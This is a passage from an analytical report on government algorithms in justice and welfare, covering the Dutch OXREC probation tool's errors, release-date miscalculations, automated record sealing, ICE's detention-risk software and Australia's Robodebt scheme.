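OXREC was not neutral between ethnic groups, even though it left out migration background. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because many people with a migration background live in the same neighbourhoods. The minister responsible, Dekker (2020), replied that the score selected by socio-economic status, not ethnicity. This doesn't answer the objection, since a measure of poverty can also separate people by origin.

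The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights lists neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Under its standards, a public body may use them only if, among other things, they substantially improve the predictions and no reasonable alternative exists. The probation service had never compared OXREC with and without them. It had stated that the neighbourhood score changed the results by only 0 to 2 percent on average, which suggests that dropping it would reduce accuracy only slightly. The Inspectorate concluded that the tool's current use was unlawful because of these two inputs.

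A member of parliament, Coenradie, raised the opposite worry, that leaving out factors linked to reoffending makes the estimates less realistic. The state secretary for justice, Van Bruggen, agreed in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) that this risk exists, and said that the service would remove an input only if it led to unjustified distinctions. The concern is fair, because underestimating danger also harms people. But to justify an input, the service has to show how much accuracy it would lose without it, not just that the input correlates with reoffending. Nobody yet knows how much accuracy would be lost by removing income.

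### One error in every case

The service used OXREC more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. If earlier years were similar, the software produced roughly 300,000 assessments before anyone fixed the swap. The software confused the same two formulas every time, whereas a probation worker might confuse two rules occasionally while her colleagues apply them correctly.

With so many cases, the error should also have been easy to find, as it was in Illinois, where follow-up records exposed the outdated parole table. But the Dutch service didn't check OXREC's predictions against outcomes after 2018, and its workers often never learn whether a client reoffends. The service saw OXREC partly as a remedy for this lack of feedback, a "mirror" in which workers could examine their own judgement. Workers were therefore comparing their judgement with a score that the service wasn't checking.

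A check that compared only the total numbers of predicted and actual reoffenders might still have missed the swap. Suppose OXREC predicts that 40 percent of 1,000 former detainees and 42 percent of 1,000 people who were never detained will reoffend, but the actual rates are 48 and 34 percent. The predicted and actual totals are both 820. Only checking the groups separately would show that OXREC predicted 80 too few reoffenders among former detainees and 80 too many among people who were never detained.

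The quickest check would have been for a programmer to invent a person, calculate his score by hand from the published formula and compare it with the software's. This needs no data on outcomes and would have exposed the swap before the first real case. The developers' validation couldn't expose it because they tested the formula, not the service's software. Because the formula was published, a Dutch defendant's lawyer could in principle have recalculated her client's score, which wasn't possible with the secret formula used for Loomis. Even so, the errors seem to have gone unnoticed until the Inspectorate examined the source code in 2025.

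Errors in software are easier to diagnose and correct than errors in human judgment once someone looks for them. The Inspectorate could state exactly what was wrong with the algorithm and since when, and a single repair corrects every later score. Nobody could date a mistaken belief shared by hundreds of probation workers that exactly, or correct it with a single change.

### The pause and what it left unanswered

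The Inspectorate warned the service in July 2025. The service repaired the swap that autumn but kept using OXREC until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Another member of parliament, Struijs, asked why it had not stopped sooner. Van Bruggen answered in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) that the service first had to prepare new working arrangements to protect the quality of its advice. Evidently the advice had come to depend heavily on a tool that advisers were only supposed to check their own judgment against.

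During the pause, workers still use the questionnaire, but checks such as a second reader replace the score. The service wants to bring OXREC back after making all the improvements, because it considers the tool good for efficiency and consistency (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). It has promised to verify all the software first. That check should include people detained for less than six months, because repairing the swap may have made their scores worse. The service and the Inspectorate also disagree about whether OXREC falls under the European Union's AI Act. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues consider that question far from settled (*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, 2026). In March 2026 Van Bruggen expected to report to parliament on progress that autumn.

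Nobody knows how many people the errors harmed. The Inspectorate did not study whether wrong scores changed the service's advice or anyone's sentence. The government says it is impossible to find out afterwards, because the advice always rests on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct. Van Bruggen also told Coenradie that there were no known cases in which the scores had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavier punishment, but this is weak evidence that none occurred if such cases cannot be identified.

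The government is probably right about individual files, but it could still learn something about the caseload as a whole. The repair in autumn 2025 raised the scores of people who had been detained and lowered those of people who had not, and workers kept using the tool for some months afterwards. If their advice became stricter for the first group and milder for the second, compared with the months before, the scores were probably influencing them. The size of the change would give a rough idea of how much the earlier errors had mattered. The CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, recommends this kind of analysis. According to Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026), the bureau argues that econometric methods can reliably measure an algorithm's effects on society, and that an evaluation should cover the algorithm, the human decisions and the measures that follow, because good predictions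 don't guarantee better results.

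## Release dates and record sealing: applying fixed rules in large numbers

Once an official knows the sentence, the days already served and the credits earned, the law usually allows only one release date. A programmer could also have checked OXREC's arithmetic by hand, but no calculation can show whether a particular man will reoffend. The stakes in computing a release date are still high, since each day of error means a day of lost freedom or of a sentence not served. Release dates are therefore a good test of whether high stakes alone should rule out automation.

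### Working out a date

Moreno, an invented Arizona prisoner, has a sentence of 1,050 days for a drug offence. He spent 70 days in jail before sentencing, and these count towards the sentence, so 980 days remain. If he earns *r* days of credit for each day he serves, he must serve

980 ÷ (1 + *r*)

days in prison. Under Arizona's old rule, prisoners earned one day for every six they served, so *r* was 1/6 and Moreno would serve 840 days. According to StateScoop's *Software glitch keeps Arizona inmates eligible for release behind bars*, a 2019 law raised the credit to three days for every seven for eligible nonviolent prisoners in programmes such as drug treatment. If Moreno earns credit at the new rate throughout, he serves 686 days and goes home 154 days sooner.

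Real cases often involve several sentences. *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (Owens, 2026) describes the case of Hadush Kebatu, whom an English court sentenced in September 2025 to terms of two, eight, four and eight months for sexual offences. One of the eight-month terms had to follow the four-month term, and the others ran at the same time, so the total was 12 months. Adding all four terms would have given 22 months, and treating them all as concurrent would have given eight. Kebatu had to serve half of the total, counted from his arrest on 8 July, which took him to 8 January 2026. But because he was a foreign national, the government could deport him after 30 percent of the total, or about 110 days, in late October.

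Applying the release rules to Moreno or Kebatu requires the right facts, the right version of the law and careful arithmetic, but no opinion about either person. Prisons have made mistakes with the facts, the law and the arithmetic.

### Held too long in Louisiana

The US Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections* (2023) examined 4,135 people whom the state released between January and April 2022. Louisiana had held 1,108 of them, more than a quarter, past their legal release dates. Half of this group were held at least 29 days too long, and 24 percent at least 90 days. These figures imply a combined total of more than 80 years of unlawful imprisonment.

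Many people had been in jail so long before sentencing that they should have gone home the day they were sentenced. The corrections department kept them until its staff had calculated a release date, and the staff couldn't start without papers from the court and the local jail. These papers took 21 days on average to arrive, and between 8 and 16 percent of the packets had missing or incorrect documents. After the papers arrived, it took another 24 days on average for the person to be released.

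The calculations were unreliable too. Staff worked out release dates partly by hand and partly with a database from 1991, and a 2019 state audit found errors in five of the 40 calculations it sampled. Prison Legal News reports that two employees, given the same hypothetical prisoner, calculated dates 186 days apart. At least one of them had made a mistake, whereas it can be hard to say which of two judges is wrong when they disagree about bail. A tested program would have given both employees the same date.

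But even perfect calculation would have removed only part of the delay, because the papers travelled mostly by post, fax or sheriff's car. In 2016 the court clerks' association offered to send them electronically, and the department refused. The US Department of Justice warned that the new software Louisiana was planning might not make delays and errors less common, because it could not receive the papers electronically or receive daily updates on whom the courts had sentenced. Some jails sent the department daily headcounts, but it failed to compare them with its own database, a simple check that could have revealed people it was holding too long.

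Louisiana has since set up an online portal for the papers, and in February 2026 it introduced software that calculates release dates automatically. The state says it has solved the problem. That month, WBRZ's *Louisiana auditors again ding prison officials* (2026) reported that state auditors had faulted the department's review of its calculations for the fifth report in a row. In August two former prisoners sued, claiming that the state held about 1,200 people too long between August 2024 and the end of 2025 (Friedmann, *Lawsuit*, 2026).

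That would be about 70 people a month, compared with 277 a month in early 2022. If the two counts are comparable, the problem shrank by roughly three quarters before the new software was in use, and faster paperwork may explain much of the drop. The claim covers that earlier period, so it isn't evidence of whether the software works, and the state has declined to provide its own data. The plaintiffs' main complaint is that no rule requires anyone to release a person within a set time. In December 2024 the Justice Department filed a lawsuit that might have imposed such a rule, but the court put it on hold two months later, after the change of president (Abufarha, 2025, *United States v. State of Louisiana*). It was still on hold in early 2026, and the judge was holding status conferences that spring.

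### A credit the software could not count

Arizona's prison software, ACIS, could apply the old credit of one day for every six served but not the one created by a new law, and it couldn't identify the prisoners who qualified. Employees saw the problem as soon as the law passed. Prison Legal News quotes an internal report from October 2020, more than a year later: "Currently this calculation is not in ACIS at all". In February 2021 whistleblowers told the radio station KJZZ that hundreds of people eligible for release were still in prison. Staff were trying to calculate release dates by hand, and according to Gizmodo the department didn't deny that the software couldn't do it.

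ACIS applied the old rule correctly but began producing wrong results when the law changed. The Illinois parole tables also went out of date, but researchers had to follow released men for years to discover this. A new statute takes effect on a known day, so a prison system can prepare by checking the program by hand on cases like Moreno's, the kind of check that would have exposed the Dutch error. If the program isn't ready in time, staff can calculate release dates by hand, starting with the prisoners closest to release. Arizona's managers had the warnings they needed to do this.

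### Freed too early in England and Wales

Releasing someone too soon attracts far more attention than releasing them too late. Prisons and courts in England and Wales released between 31 and 81 people a year in error from 2006/07 to 2022/23, according to the House of Commons Library's *Prisoners released in error*. The number rose to 115 in 2023/24 and 262 in 2024/25. The Ministry of Justice's *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026) gives a provisional figure of 179 for 2025/26.

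Kebatu was one of the 179. On 24 October 2025 an escort was due to take him from Chelmsford prison to an immigration removal centre, but the prison released him instead. The prison had his dates right. Real World Data Science's *Data Quality Under the Lens* (2026) attributes the error to paper notes that poorly trained staff misread, and argues that most mistaken releases result from poor data. Of the four problems Owens's review discusses, better arithmetic addresses only miscalculated sentences, not missed information, wrongly recorded court outcomes or mistaken identity.

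The UK government has promised up to £82 million for digital and AI measures across the criminal justice system, including up to £20 million in 2026–27 for digitising sentence calculation, new tools for staff and more AI in prisons. Mistaken releases had already fallen before that financial year began, from about 18 a month between April and November 2025 to between eight and ten a month from December to March. The figures for the latest months are the most likely to rise as late reports come in. If the fall is real, tighter checks by staff might explain it, but the new money can't. In a parliamentary debate in May 2026, reported by Westminster Brief, an opposition member said that the justice secretary had called the new checks the strongest ever, but that prisons were still freeing people by mistake every week.

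The rules are part of the difficulty. Some prisoners leave automatically after 40 percent of their sentence, others after 50 or 66 percent, and the Institute for Government notes that the official guide to calculating dates runs to 144 pages. The rules changed again on 1 October 2026, and the Institute for Government's *How will the new prison early release scheme work?* explains that most adults serving a standard sentence will now leave earlier than their original date. Two weeks later, The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) linked the scheme to AI.

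When a change in the law affects many release dates, the case for software is strong, because one tested revision can update every date, while clerks would have to rework the files one at a time. But one bad line of code could wrongly free or hold people all over the country, so the revision has to be checked by hand first. AI may be more useful for the paperwork than for the arithmetic. A language model can read a scanned court order and fill in the fields, and ordinary code can then apply the law the same way every time. Someone still has to compare the fields with the court's record, because a misread order produces a wrong date.

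### Sealing records by computer query

Clearing old criminal records is a similar task. Sealing a record hides it from most employers and landlords, while the police and courts can still see it. About one in three American adults had a criminal record in 2018. Hustedt, Bechtel and Lattimore (2025) count more than 42,000 legal restrictions that can apply to people with convictions in *Understanding the Intent and Impact*. Traditionally, anyone who wanted a record sealed had to petition for it. Clara, a Pennsylvanian quoted in the Clean Slate Initiative's *Unlocking the Full Promise of Clean Slate*, said this could take half a year, and she found the wait nerve-wracking.

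In 2018, Pennsylvania passed the first statewide law to automate record sealing. The CSG Justice Center's *Webinar* (2018) describes the idea as using computer queries instead of individual petitions to seal minor convictions and cases that ended without a conviction. Under the statute, the state courts' administrative office searches its database every month for cases that meet the criteria and sends the list to the state police. The police compare it with their own files and report any case that doesn't qualify or doesn't match. Courts then order the remaining records sealed.

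The hard part is linking each record to the right person. Suppose the law seals a misdemeanour after seven years without another conviction, and a woman named Reed was convicted of one in 2015. The program has to find her case, confirm that the offence qualifies and look for later convictions. If a clerk mistyped her birth date in a 2019 conviction, the program may treat her as two people and seal a record it should have left open. If it attaches a stranger's conviction to her, it wrongly leaves her record open. And if nobody entered the outcome of an old case that prosecutors dropped, the program can't tell that the case is over.

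In the first year, more than 1.1 million people had records sealed, according to Law360's *How Pa. Is Setting The Pace On Clean Slate Reform*. The Clean Slate Initiative's *Research Brief* reports that the total has since passed 40 million records for over 1.6 million people. That is about 25 records per person, so a "record" here is presumably a single charge or entry, not a whole case. In 2023 the state extended the law to some low-level felonies and shortened the waiting periods.

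The best evidence on errors comes from a study led by the law professor Colleen Chien and funded by the Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for these laws. The Initiative's *New Research Demonstrates How Automated Sealing Laws are Living up to Their Promise* reports that 98 percent of the non-conviction records that states had suppressed did not appear in commercial background checks. But in Pennsylvania and Nebraska, up to a third of the charges that qualified had not been sealed at first. That figure is an upper estimate from samples taken before and after the rules changed, and some of the charges may still have been waiting to be processed. Pennsylvania cleared its backlog in August 2025, according to the Initiative's *Clean Slate Momentum Builds in Pennsylvania as Auto-Sealing Backlog Hits 2025 Target* (2025). A backlog presumably contains only records that the system has recognised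 as eligible, so clearing it doesn't help people whose records the query missed.

### Whether sealing changed people's lives

The effect on jobs is less clear. Amanda Agan and colleagues used tax data to follow young Pennsylvanians whose non-conviction records the state cleared between June 2019 and June 2020. The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* reports that their wages and employment did not differ significantly from those of a comparison group. By contrast, the Initiative's *New Research on the Intent and Impact of Clean Slate Policies* cites a study of Michigan in which wages rose by more than 22 percent within a year of expungement by petition.

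The Michigan figure is weak evidence about automation. People who go through a long petition process may already be looking for a better job, and they were clearing convictions, which probably deter employers more than dropped charges do. Agan and colleagues used a stronger method but studied only the first and mildest category of records. Neither study shows how automatically sealing convictions affects earnings.

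People may also fail to benefit because nobody has told them. The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Survey Confirms Impact of Clean Slate Policies* found that more than half of eligible people surveyed in three states didn't know their state had such a law. Among those with automatically sealed records, 42 percent reported improvements in work and finances, though the survey can't show how many would have improved anyway. Interviews described in the group's *Unlocking the Full Promise of Clean Slate* suggest that uncertainty about a record keeps some people from applying for jobs or housing even after the state has sealed it. Someone who petitions for sealing learns the result, but an automatic system has to notify people. A letter or a website where they can look up their own record would be cheap compared with a court hearing.

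Even if sealing records never raised earnings, it would still carry out the legislature's decision. *Clean Slate Implementation*, a presentation of research in nine states, describes automation as moving the burden from the individual to the state and the decision from people to algorithms. When the criteria are fixed, moving the decision loses little, and it most helps people who could never have managed a petition.

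### Granting by software, refusing by hand

These cases suggest that software may grant liberty automatically, but a person must review refusals. Only someone who is refused what the law gives him needs to argue with an official, and he may know about a missing credit or a mistaken identity. Louisiana's parole algorithm does the opposite, since a person can be denied a hearing because of a score, but only people can grant parole. Australia's Robodebt scheme likewise automated demands for money.

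The rule works well for sealing. If the program wrongly seals Reed's record, an employer doesn't learn about an old misdemeanour, and a court can unseal the record later. Release from prison is a harder case, because a mistaken release can hurt other people, and recapturing the prisoner doesn't undo that harm. Owens met the father of Kebatu's 14-year-old victim and found that the release had retraumatised the family.

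A person should confirm each release beforehand, checking the prisoner's identity, any other warrants and any arrangement to hand the prisoner over to another authority. This needn't delay anyone, because most release dates are known months in advance and staff can finish the check early. For people due for release on the day of sentencing, the court and the prison would have to exchange papers electronically and finish the check within hours. Without a deadline, checks pile up and people are held for weeks after they should be free, as happened in Louisiana, even though nobody has refused to release them.

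Prisoners can do some of the checking themselves if the prison shows them the facts and steps behind their release dates. Moreno has every reason to report a date that is 154 days too late, but much less reason to report one that is too early. Staff should therefore focus their audits on early releases, and an official with the power to correct dates should answer complaints about late ones. Louisiana had a telephone line for worried families, but as recently as 2019 callers heard that calculations took about four and a half months.

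The rule's main weakness is that when the software misses an eligible record, it produces no refusal for anyone to review. Sending every unsealed record to an official would restore the workload that automation was meant to remove. A state can instead draw a few hundred court files at random each year, check by hand which ones qualify, and count how many of those the program missed. If it missed 60 of 300 eligible records, the query is failing about a fifth of eligible people, and the state can look for the cause. The state should also keep the petition route open for people the program still misses.

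Officials can work out the correct release date, or whether a record should be sealed, and check the software's answers against theirs before it is used on real cases and again whenever the law changes. Nobody can test a bail algorithm's decisions to detain this way. High stakes justify insisting on these tests, but they don't justify leaving the calculation to clerks, two of whom may reach answers six months apart.

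## Immigration detention: an algorithm changed to stop recommending release

For many of the people whom US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and wants to deport, the choice between detention and release has no right answer that can be checked, unlike a prisoner's release date, which anyone can check against the statute and the court papers. The law requires ICE to detain some groups, such as people with certain convictions. The government "may" detain the others while their cases continue, or release them with or without a bond, a deposit of at least $1,500. Since early 2013, a program called the Risk Classification Assessment has advised ICE officers across the country on this choice, in 350,000 to 450,000 cases a year.

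Immigration detention is not a criminal punishment, and the Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to keep people from absconding or endangering others. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022) explains that the algorithm was meant to reduce detention by limiting it to people who posed one of those risks. ICE then rewrote the algorithm's rules several times, and in June 2017 removed its ability to recommend release.

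### Points, cut-offs and a grid

The formula was secret until Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed it in *Manipulating Risk* from documents they had sued to obtain. An officer first records any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or serious illness, and the program checks whether the law requires detention. It then calculates two scores. The danger score counts criminal charges and convictions, warrants for violent crimes and suspected gang membership. The flight score rises with past immigration violations and falls with ties such as a settled address or a child who is a US citizen.

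The program uses cut-offs to classify each of the two scores as low, medium or high, then uses a grid to convert the two levels into a recommendation. At first the grid had four possible results: release, detention with a bond, detention without a bond, and "supervisor to determine", which meant the program made no recommendation. A supervisor makes the final decision and must give a reason for disagreeing with the program, but doesn't have to look at the facts behind the scores.

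Soon after its national launch, the program already recommended release in only 0.8 percent of cases, while supervisors released about 10 percent. Even among people with a special vulnerability whom it could legally release, ICE detained 63 percent.

### One file under three sets of rules

Elena, an invented visitor, came to the United States on a visa, and officials believe she abused it. The police once found her with a friend's pills. Prosecutors dropped the charge, but the program counts dropped charges. She has lived with her family at the same address for years, has a child who is a US citizen, and has a lawyer. If nothing else in her file scores, the rules that Evans and Koulish published give these results:

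| Rules in force | Danger score | Flight score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2014 | 2 (low) | −5 (low) | Release |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 4 (medium) | −10 (low) | Supervisor to determine |
| From February 2015 | 4 (medium) | 4 (medium) | Detain without bond |

ICE changed its scoring rules while Elena's file stayed the same. In January 2014, it doubled the points for possessing drugs other than marijuana and lowered the maximum score for low danger from 4 to 3. In February 2015, it reduced the credit for family ties, stopped counting whether a person had a lawyer and added seven points for abusing a visa. It also began recommending detention without bond for people with two medium scores.

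Some changes were more lenient. The 2014 rules gave more credit for family ties, and the 2015 rules stopped counting most traffic offences, so some people did better than before.

ICE said it made the 2014 changes so that supervisors would need to overrule the program less often. In early 2013 they had overruled it in a quarter of cases. In about 30 percent of cases involving drunk driving, for example, they refused the bond that the program recommended. ICE changed the program to fit the habits of the officers it was meant to guide, although the disagreements might have shown either that the program was too lenient or that the supervisors were too strict. ICE could have found out which by checking whether released people committed crimes or missed hearings, but Evans and Koulish found no sign in the documents that it had.

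The 2015 changes matched the Obama administration's priorities for deportation. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 added 14 points to a person's flight-risk score, enough by itself to make the score high. A government may reasonably choose to deport recent arrivals first, but that choice doesn't make them more likely to hide.

The danger score had a similar problem from the start. A drunk-driving charge counted for seven points, as many as intentional homicide, in the program's recommendations on whether to detain someone, but it counted as a low-severity offence in recommendations on how secure the detention centre should be. ICE would have used the same rating for both if seven points had been an honest estimate of danger.

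### June 2017

After taking office in January 2017, President Trump signed an executive order to end what he called "catch and release". On 5 June, ICE removed release from the program's possible recommendations. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, later said it did this to align the program with the order, according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The public learned of the change a year later from Reuters. An ICE spokesman told Reuters that staff could still override the program.

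Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the algorithm stopped recommending release. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. The suddenness of the drop is good evidence that the software caused it, since the people ICE arrested are unlikely to have changed overnight. But ICE also changed the flight-risk scores and made the program refer two thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and Hausman couldn't separate the effects of these changes.

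Before June 2017, officers rejected well over half of the program's recommendations to release someone and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards, the program recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, and officers overrode it only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone. Judges in Dane County hardly changed their bail decisions when they saw a score, but they are independent, whereas ICE officers answer to the managers who control the program.

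The software was only one cause of the stricter decisions. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) reports that officers began departing from the program's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the rules changed. The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* cites a Reuters finding that ICE detained more than 43,000 people with no criminal history in 2017, three times as many as in 2016. That increase partly reflects whom ICE chose to arrest, so the program can't account for all of it.

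### What the judge found in New York

In New York the fall was much steeper. Two detained men, Jose Velesaca and Abraham Uzategui, sued in 2020 on behalf of people whom ICE's New York office was holding without bond. They claimed that the office had secretly stopped releasing almost anyone. Hellerstein (2020), in *Velesaca v. Decker*, the federal judge's opinion, sets out figures that Hausman had calculated for the plaintiffs from ICE's own data:

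| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released without bond | 16% | Under 2% |
| All cases: bond set | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Low danger and low flight risk: released without bond | 40% | 3% |
| Low danger and low flight risk: bond set | 7% | 1% |
| Low danger and low flight risk: detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

These averages cover several years, so they also reflect local policy and earlier changes, which Hausman's national comparison was designed to exclude. The definition of "low" also changed in 2014 and 2015, but that could hardly explain why the New York office went from detaining about half of the people its program rated low on both scores to detaining nearly all of them.

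Federal law bars courts from reviewing an officer's discretionary decision about one person, so the plaintiffs challenged the policy. ICE said that it had no blanket policy of refusing release and that officers considered every case individually. It didn't argue that such a policy would be legal. A senior official pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending charges, and that more people nationwide were missing their immigration hearings.

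Hellerstein replied that ICE had not shown a sharp change in either figure around 2017, which would be needed to explain such a sudden fall. ICE's New York arrests of people with no criminal background had risen. He concluded that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed and that it broke ICE's own regulations, which require a decision about each individual. He ordered the New York office to stop using any practice stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017.

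A detained person could already ask an immigration judge for release, but often only after weeks in jail. Velesaca first appeared before a judge 25 days after his arrest. The judge later refused him bond because of his drunk-driving record, so an individual assessment doesn't always lead to release.

The program also helped expose the policy, because it recorded a risk level for each person, which let the plaintiffs show that ICE was detaining people it had rated low risk. If officers had become stricter without a scoring system, ICE could have argued more plausibly that the people it arrested had become more dangerous.

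### The case for central control

ICE has 24 regional offices, and before the program they treated similar people very differently. Some detained everyone arrested for drunk driving, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. A shared formula can reduce such differences and saves officers time by using criminal and immigration records already in ICE's databases. But ICE told supervisors that local bond policies still applied, which removed much of the promised consistency. The later changes made decisions more uniform mainly by detaining nearly everyone.

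ICE's concern about flight is legitimate, because someone who disappears can avoid deportation. But Evans and Koulish cite studies in which most immigrants attended their hearings, and the untested flight-risk scores were weak evidence of who would miss theirs.

A stronger argument for ICE is that voters elect a president partly to set immigration policy, and officers shouldn't be free to ignore it. Changing the program effectively makes thousands of officers follow a new policy. But voters and courts can judge a policy only if they know about it. New Jersey changed its bail recommendations for gun charges through a public law, whereas ICE announced its 2014 and 2015 changes in emails to its field offices. ICE could have published each version of the rules and kept its risk estimates separate from its detention policy. A supervisor who saw "high flight risk" would then have known that the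 label meant more than a recent date of entry.

Secrecy also made ordinary mistakes harder to catch. The program treated people facing deportation for violating a protection order as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had not required it. Evans and Koulish think thousands of people may have been wrongly denied bond because of this error. A lawyer could have found it by comparing the rule with the statute, but ICE didn't show the program's results to detained people, their lawyers or immigration judges.

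### Britain's tool for choosing the next case

The UK Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) at an earlier stage than the US program, which advises on whether to detain someone already under arrest. IPIC searches immigration records and suggests which person officials should consider next, and for what action. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that staff have more time for casework because they no longer have to search for the next suitable record.

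This delegates less, since a caseworker still has to decide what to do about the person. But if 1,000 people are equally liable to removal and officials have time to review only 100, a rule that puts recent arrivals first largely determines who faces removal, however carefully officials decide each case. As with the US program, managers can change the results by changing the rule.

Britain's program has also been secret. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the campaign group spent a year making information requests before it learned how IPIC worked. The Home Office eventually released manuals and a training guide. According to PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms*, the training materials require caseworkers to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. ICE supervisors and Dutch probation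 workers face the same imbalance.

Asking officials for reasons when they depart from a program's recommendation is sensible because it creates a record that managers can learn from, but a busy official can avoid the extra work by agreeing with the program. Requiring a short reason for every decision to detain or remove someone, whatever the program recommends, would take away that incentive. It would take more time, but mistakes in these decisions do the most harm to the person.

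In August 2025 Privacy International asked the ICO, the regulator, to act against IPIC and a second program, used in reviews of electronic tagging (*ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, 2025). Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could be banned from using them unlawfully.

### Individual assessment in 2025 and 2026

A government can also make the scores irrelevant by classifying more people as subject to mandatory detention. Under the rules that Evans and Koulish describe, the program recommends detention without bond for anyone charged under the mandatory detention law, however low their scores. In July 2025 ICE took the position that people who had entered the country without inspection had no right to a bond hearing, even if they had lived there for years. The Board of Immigration Appeals, whose rulings bind immigration judges,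 agreed in September in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado*. Many federal trial judges rejected this reading and ordered hearings or releases.

The Velesaca case ended in a 2022 settlement that promised individual decisions in New York, but only for people whom the law allows ICE to release. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers returned to court in March 2025 and said that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the practice had outlasted the administration that began it. The Bronx Defenders, one of the groups that brought the case, report in *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* that a judge has since ordered ICE to honour the settlement and placed it under continued monitoring.

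ICE still relies on risk labels that it doesn't explain. According to a 2025 ruling published by Legal Services NYC (2025), ICE said a man's "risk classification" required it to hold him in a particular county jail. The judge noted that ICE gave no details of the classification or of the assault charge behind it.

ICE still releases people from detention. In August 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calculated from ICE's data that the agency was releasing 184 people a day, 41 percent of whom had criminal convictions or pending charges. That total alone doesn't show how many people were released because an ICE officer assessed them and chose to release them, and how many because a judge ordered it.

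## Australia's Robodebt: automated demands on welfare recipients

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to compare two sets of official records and billed welfare recipients when the figures didn't match. The software made no forecasts, so its task seems closer to calculating a release date, which software can do well, than to predicting a crime. But the government had no legal basis for bills that rested on this comparison alone. It sent such bills to about 433,000 people, for a total of at least A$1.763 billion, or roughly A$4,070 each on average.

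### A year's income divided by 26

The affected benefits, such as those for unemployed people and students, depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. The tax office usually had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The software therefore used "income averaging", as the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. It spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the averaged income implied a smaller benefit than the person had received, the software treated the difference as a possible debt.

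A hypothetical hotel cook earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefits. Her job then ends, and for the next 13 fortnights she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, so the software assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Suppose for simplicity that the full benefit is A$520 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to A$70. The software calculates that Tess received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850. Sam, who also claimed for 13 fortnights, actually earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid it from Centrelink.

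| | Tess | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Income on the tax record | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Real overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Overpayment according to averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

No calculation can tell Tess from Sam using the annual total, because their totals are identical. A few payslips would do it at once.

Averaging doesn't always produce a false debt. A man on benefit who earns nothing one fortnight and A$1,000 the next is entitled to A$590 over the four weeks, while averaging would give him A$640. If he earns A$2,000 in the second fortnight instead, he is entitled to A$520, but averaging would give him only A$140. The false debts therefore fell mainly on people who worked in bursts. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme,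 identifies people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

### From a legal warning to compensation

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might conflict with it. A February 2015 briefing to ministers stated that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal drafted for Cabinet a few weeks later stated that no new legislation was needed and that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

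The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Beach (2026), another Federal Court judge, quotes its findings about two ministers in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he didn't ask why the advice about legislation had apparently changed. It also found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister from 2016, abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Both men rejected the findings. The Commission thought that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised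 it then.

The government kept Robodebt for almost three more years. In November 2019, in a test case brought by Deanna Amato, it agreed to a court declaration that her debt was invalid. The following year it promised to cancel all debts based on averaged income and refund the A$751 million it had collected from about 381,000 people.

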